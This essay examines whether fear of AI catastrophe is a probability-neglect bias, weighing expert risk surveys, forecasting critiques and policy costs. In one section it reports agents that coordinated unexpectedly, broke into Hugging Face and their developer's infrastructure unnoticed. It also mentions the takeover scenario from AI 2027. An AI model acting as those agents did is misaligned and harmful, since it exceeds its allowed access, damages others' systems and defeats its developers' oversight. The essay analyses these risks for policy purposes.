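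People considered the hazards at the far end of Slovic's dread axis very risky and wanted government to regulate them strictly. So far, people want AI regulated too, but without most of the dread. The Italian workers gave chatbots middling scores, and extinction was the theme least able to mobilize people, yet large majorities of Australians want tighter rules. People could want regulation without much fear if they distrust companies and feel that nobody understands the technology. They can also tell a pollster that the government should do more without giving anything up.

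This judgment applies to AI as people know it now. A fairer test would list an AI catastrophe beside nuclear war and pandemics and describe it just as concretely. People might well rate it as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and able to kill vast numbers, which are most of the characteristics that make up dread risk. Those high scores would partly reflect the description, though, so the ratings of gut-level dread would be the most interesting.

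### How to test for probability neglect

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, and Kestin and Soares asked people for their own estimates. Neither method shows whether people would be less afraid of the same catastrophe if it were a hundred times less likely. Noetel reports responses to one question about a 1% risk and another about cutting a risk from 5% to 0.5%, but one question offered benefits and the other a delay, so comparing the responses can't isolate the effect of probability.

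Researchers could test for probability neglect directly by telling one group that delaying advanced AI would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and another group that it would cut the risk from 0.05% to 0.005%. They would then ask each person for the longest delay they would support. The second cut is a hundredth of the first. If each year of delay does about the same harm, someone who would wait ten years for the first should wait only about five weeks for the second. This is just as true for Mira, because the loss of future generations is also a hundred times less likely. If both groups named about ten years, they would be neglecting probability.

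To find out whether fear was the cause, the researchers would need other groups to consider a milder harm at the same odds, such as AI causing a year-long recession. They would also have to ask people what they believe the true risk is. If participants in both groups distrusted the stated figures and assumed the risk was about 10%, they would name similar delays without neglecting probability. The ranges used at Harvard would be too coarse to measure these beliefs, because the lowest, "under 5%", groups people who think the chance is one in 25 with people who think it is one in a billion.

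## Is fear of an AI catastrophe a bias that policy should correct?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. Critics replied that such fears come from science fiction and made-up numbers. If the critics are right, a government should treat fear of AI like fear of sharks and try to calm people instead of acting on their fear.

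### The case for calling it a bias

Some critics object to the stories told about AI catastrophe. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes a scene from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project. In the scene, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors. Details like these make a scene easier to picture but less likely, because all of them have to come true.

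Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, complained in 2023 that people who fear AI add one dubious assumption to another, in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, such as a company building an AI far more capable than people and then losing control of it, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore lead to estimates that differ tenfold. But a catastrophe could also happen in ways nobody has described, so the overall risk could be high even if any one scenario is unlikely.

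The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object mainly to the probability estimates. In 2024 they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and in 2026 they reissued it with a new introduction and "(still)" added to the title. They say people would ask for evidence if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Yet estimates of the chance of extinction by AI circulate among policymakers even though no tested method produced them. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which suggests she was hardly treating the figure as a real probability.

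Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternity in hell outweighs everything else. Some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. If they treat that loss as infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite too, so a one-in-a-billion chance justifies the same effort as a one-in-ten chance. They would then respond to the odds as Owen does, but because of arithmetic rather than fear.

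Together, these critics argue that a vivid story frightens people, and that experts who share the fear express it as a percentage, which makes it look like a scientific result. Because the outcome is the end of humanity, they say, few people ask whether the figure should be 10% or 0.0001%, and governments restrict a useful technology. The pattern the critics describe is close to what Sunstein meant by probability neglect.

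Most of these critics do not think AI is safe. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting works well for many questions but not for extinction by AI, and they do not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead anyone.

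### How likely do experts think it is?

Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", in several ways. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 AI researchers answered a question in 2023 about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) spent months trying to persuade each other. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey of researchers from December 2024. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project in which AI programs forecast disasters that AI might cause.

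| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Median 10%, middle half 1% to 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%, middle half about 0% to 1% |
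| AI programs, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% |

Some individuals give much higher figures. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

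The rows of the table are hard to compare. "Disempowerment" could mean that everyone survives but people no longer control their own future, so the 5% from 2023 is not a 5% chance that everyone dies. The estimates also cover different periods, and some have no deadline. Forecasters may differ, too, in whether they expect governments to step in. An estimate of 1% that assumes strict regulation is not a reason to go without that regulation.

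The people who estimate the risk may also be unusual. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many researchers enter the field because they already believe AI can change the world. Superforecasters are better at combining different kinds of evidence, but many belong to communities that worry about extinction. Few people in the tournament changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. This suggests that their estimates depended heavily on what they already believed.

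A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that they can judge very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows but never gives a figure below 1%. When the true probability is one in a million, the second forecaster's figure is 10,000 times too high. But such events are so rare that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens. A cautious forecaster therefore has a reason to choose the high end of any range.

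These are good reasons to suspect that some estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but they leave those aside on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI have to justify the restrictions. That is fair to a company that would lose its freedom to build something, but people who would bear the danger can reply that the company also has to justify exposing them to it.

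### At what probability would the fear be excessive?

The expected number of deaths from an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people is eight billion times the probability that it happens. The table gives this number for several probabilities, along with the yearly average if the danger lasts for the 74 years to 2100.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths | Average per year |
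|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 108,000 |
| 0.38% | 30 million | 411,000 |
| 5% | 400 million | 5.4 million |

If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a million, AI would be about as deadly as commercial aviation, which kills around 150 people a year by the figure Noetel uses. Someone who counts only deaths would have no reason to make AI a top government priority. At one in a thousand, it would deserve as much attention as many diseases do. At 5%, hardly any other danger would compare with it, and a calm official who cared only about saving lives would do far more than most governments do.

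Whether the fear is excessive depends almost entirely on which row is right. The charge of bias holds if the true probability is very low and people have good reason to know it. None of the medians in the previous table is close to one in a million. Critics think those medians are worthless, but even if they are right, that doesn't show the danger is tiny, because an estimate with no method behind it may be too low as well as too high.

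People can still neglect probability whatever the true risk is. Owen might be terrified of AI, hear that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and be right to want strict rules. But if he would want the same rules at a chance of one in a billion, he has reached a sensible policy by luck. A government should judge the policy by the evidence for the danger, not by how its supporters came to favor it.

### Does anyone know the probability?

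Narayanan and Kapoor explain why nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. There are no similar cases for an AI catastrophe. People have suggested comparing it with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether companies will build an AI far more capable than people, or whether they could control it.

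Scientists can sometimes use a theory to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases, so they can estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy civilization. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No comparable theory links small failures of AI to the end of humanity.

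In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking about ignorance separately from probability. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Only one side is certain to have a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides are like the visible ones, you might say the probability is 1/3. All three answers are correct, but only the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know.

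Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. In his method, a probability is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the strength of all the evidence, for and against. Suppose both groups give the evidence for a catastrophe a strength of 0.0005. If the skeptics give the evidence against it a strength of 0.4995, their probability is 0.0005 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1%. If the concerned group gives the evidence against it only 0.0015, its probability is 0.0005 ÷ 0.002, or 25%. The two groups could therefore agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that they reasoned this way, since nobody asked them how they weighed the evidence.

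His method has its own problems. He shows that when two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, the result of combining their estimates depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| The remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule for combining the experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
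| "There will be no catastrophe" | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Yager's rule treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule spreads it over the other answers in proportion. An official could choose the first row to get a frightening number or the second to get a reassuring one. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. He advises officials who ask an expert for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, and this advice is more useful than his formulas.

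Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that people who don't know a probability can sometimes give a range, such as above 1% and under 10%. A range may be enough to make a decision without inventing a number or following maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome. A risk analyst whom Marcus quotes thinks the probability of doom matters only for particular decisions, so people should first work out how high it would have to be to change their decision.

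Suppose that safety tests costing $50 billion would remove a tenth of the danger. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the tests are worth their cost as long as the chance of extinction is above one in 160,000. Now suppose that halting AI development for years would remove half of the danger and cost $200 trillion in lost growth. The halt is worth its cost only if the chance is above 0.5%. These costs and benefits are invented, but they show why good estimates matter much more for drastic measures. The median estimate of the AI experts in the tournament would justify both policies, while that of the superforecasters would justify only the tests.

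One reader of Hanania's article wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This may not be probability neglect, though it resembles it, because both figures are high enough to justify either policy in the example. Comparing 2% with one in a million would be a much better test.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and say these would probably increase the danger. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, where their essay also appeared, Aryeh Englander raised an objection that the essay doesn't answer. He argued that if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work well if the danger is high.

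Defenders of forecasting add that people can be held accountable for predictions they put in numbers. Someone who says AI "might" be dangerous can never be wrong. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that if people state probabilities, we can see over time who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions that will eventually have an answer, such as when an AI will pass a certain test. But no record would be long enough for us to know who forecasts extinction accurately, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of two forecasters shows.

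The probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore best described as uncertain within some limits. Experts cannot justify an estimate of 5% over one of 0.5%, but critics have not justified an estimate of one in a million. Until someone justifies a figure that low, officials have no good grounds for treating fear of an AI catastrophe in general as a mistake, though they may have grounds for correcting particular beliefs about it.

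### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found unexpected ways to coordinate, and the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. He says the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure.

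Nobody died, but the attack is evidence about future danger, just as a small reactor accident can reveal a design fault. People can use it to revise whatever estimate they started with. Suppose the attack was three times as likely if AI is heading for a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% should raise it to about 3%. An estimate of 25% should rise to 50%, and one in a million should rise to three in a million. The factor of three is invented, and people will disagree about the real figure too. But someone whose estimate doesn't change must think the attack was equally likely either way.

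The attack shows that agents can act together in ways their developer never anticipated, and that a leading company can fail to contain or even notice them. It shows much less about whether an AI could kill billions of people. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) argued that nobody had yet observed any of the things a catastrophe would require, such as an AI that keeps improving itself or one that plans strategically by itself. A swarm of agents that coordinates an attack by itself makes that claim less reassuring, though it doesn't disprove it.

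In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. The decision is evidence of danger, since the company would have liked to sell the model. But anyone who counts only that is using the news to confirm a fear, because the decision is also evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a dangerous product. That should make a catastrophe seem somewhat less likely.

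Some fears go well beyond this evidence. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI has many real risks but rejects the claim that it will kill everyone by 2030. Forecasts from the AI programs that Harford describes give a chance below 0.5% that AI kills about a billion people by then. In *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, The Irish Times (2026) asks in a headline whether to invest in a pension. Even if the 10% were right, there would be a 90% chance of needing the pension, so someone who stops saving for this reason has made a mistake that information could correct. The same is true of someone who expects the particular events of *AI 2027*, or who thinks a chatbot secretly hates its users.

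### Consent, control and irreversibility

Better estimates of the risk would not answer every complaint about AI. A skier can avoid the risk of skiing by not skiing, but a farmer in Kenya who never uses a chatbot would still die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. Nobody has asked for his consent, and he can't vote for the governments that regulate the companies. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008. The executives also stand to gain far more money than the farmer, though he might benefit from any new medicines developed with AI.

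These complaints would still matter if the danger proved small, but they would justify much less. If the chance of extinction by 2100 were one in a million, the farmer's yearly risk would be about one in 74 million, less than half the risk of a single flight. People impose much larger risks on each other by driving. He could still reasonably want companies to publish their safety tests and pay for the harm they do, but he could hardly demand that the world give up a useful technology.

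Irreversibility is different because it makes the loss itself larger. Suppose Mira thinks losing all future generations is a thousand times as bad as eight billion deaths. At one in a million, the danger would matter to her about as much as eight million expected deaths, but she should care 50,000 times less than she would at 5%. As long as she gives the future a finite weight, however large, her concern shrinks with the odds, and the comparison with Pascal's wager does not apply to her.

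Some people's fear of extinction may also come from distrust of companies. By the test for telling a value from an error, someone mainly concerned about corporate power should worry less if a public body took control of the most dangerous systems, even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same. An official who offered only lower estimates of that chance would not address this person's concern.

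### Dismissing a danger because it is strange

Critics of AI fears often point out how old the story is. Prospect traces it back to *Frankenstein* and to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says the warnings sound like the plot of a blockbuster. Such stories may explain why people find a robot uprising easy to imagine, but they aren't evidence about what AI will do. Novelists described atomic bombs and journeys to the moon long before either was possible.

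People can also underestimate a danger because nothing like it has happened. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* attributes fear of new technology partly to status quo bias, the tendency to overvalue what people already have. The same bias could make someone assume that the future will be like the past. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh said that economists have neglected human extinction because their tools work best for small changes and for risks they can price. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among the public, who were less moved by messages about extinction than by messages about jobs.

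Critics of AI fears have sometimes underestimated AI progress. Alexander, a blogger, claims in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker has thought further progress implausible at each stage since 2019, when the best-known language model was GPT-2. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable these models would become. This is a reason to distrust anyone's feeling that a more capable AI is absurd, but the claim that such an AI would kill people needs separate evidence.

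A third worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued in Prospect that rules for a "future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among the people they surveyed, but a legislature has less time than the public and can pass only so many laws. Harford notes that people may also forget about nuclear war or pandemics. In the AI forecasts he cites, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 8.5% from any cause and less than 5% from AI alone.

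### What caution would cost

The most drastic proposals would stop some research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that countries halt dangerous advances until they can proceed safely, while people keep using AI that is already safe. People would keep the medical software they have now but lose whatever better software would have come next, and some might die for lack of it.

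Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent 1% of the 60 million deaths that happen each year. Each year of delay would then result in 600,000 deaths. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, even a one-year delay that removed all of the danger would prevent only 8,000 expected deaths, and would be a terrible mistake. If the chance is one in a thousand, a one-year delay that removed a tenth of the danger would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, slightly more than the 600,000 it would cause. At 5%, the same delay would prevent 40 million. It is equally careless to ignore the deaths that AI could prevent and to ignore the chance of extinction.

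In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic precautions could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. That is easier if AI spreads slowly, but AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that it will. It also disputes that people could control a superintelligent AI that didn't share their goals.

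Warnings about powerful AI may even speed up its development. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says that people who predicted immensely powerful AI gave the companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they needed the technology. It is hard to know how much difference this made, since the companies were also advertising themselves. But campaigners who want to slow AI down should consider whether a frightening message will make defense ministries want it more.

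### Who should decide?

Experts could estimate the danger, and the public, through its representatives, could decide how much danger is acceptable. Experts have no special authority on the second question. An engineer may know more than a nurse about how often AI agents escape from tests, but not about whether longer lives would justify a 1% chance of catastrophe.

At present, companies often decide both how dangerous a model is and how much danger is too much, as OpenAI did when it withheld its model. It may have judged well, but the people who would have borne the danger had no part in the decision, and they would have had none if the company had released the model. A government could instead set the limit in public and have independent testers check whether a model is within it.

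Experts' estimates of AI risk are hard to separate from their values. Experts who work for AI companies may gain or lose money by their answers, and those who fear AI may have joined the field because of that fear. Kahan and Slovic argue that experts' values affect their estimates, and this applies strongly where there is so little evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think officials who restrict people's freedom must be able to explain the probabilities they rely on, so a bare average from a survey should not count. Asking experts for their reasons, and for the strength of the evidence on each side, would at least let other people see where an estimate depends on a value judgment.

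American law shows how hard it could be to meet a strict demand for numbers. The leading opinion in the benzene case suggested that a risk of one in a thousand might well be enough to justify regulation, and most of the median estimates for AI are higher than that. But an agency would have to defend its figure in court, and researchers still have no agreed way to calculate one. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international list of research priorities from July 2026, includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. If a court insisted on a proven number today, governments would in effect have to wait to regulate.

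Rules that change with the evidence are a better answer than waiting. A government could require cheap tests now, tighten the rules if agents escape again, and relax them if several years of independent tests go well. It would have to react to small events, because after an extinction nobody would be left to change the rules. Similarly, the forecasting project that Harford describes covers losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can observe these and might learn something about larger disasters. Nobody knows how much they would learn without a theory like the one for asteroids. It would therefore make sense to decide which events should trigger stricter rules, before the next incident frightens people or a run of good years makes them careless.
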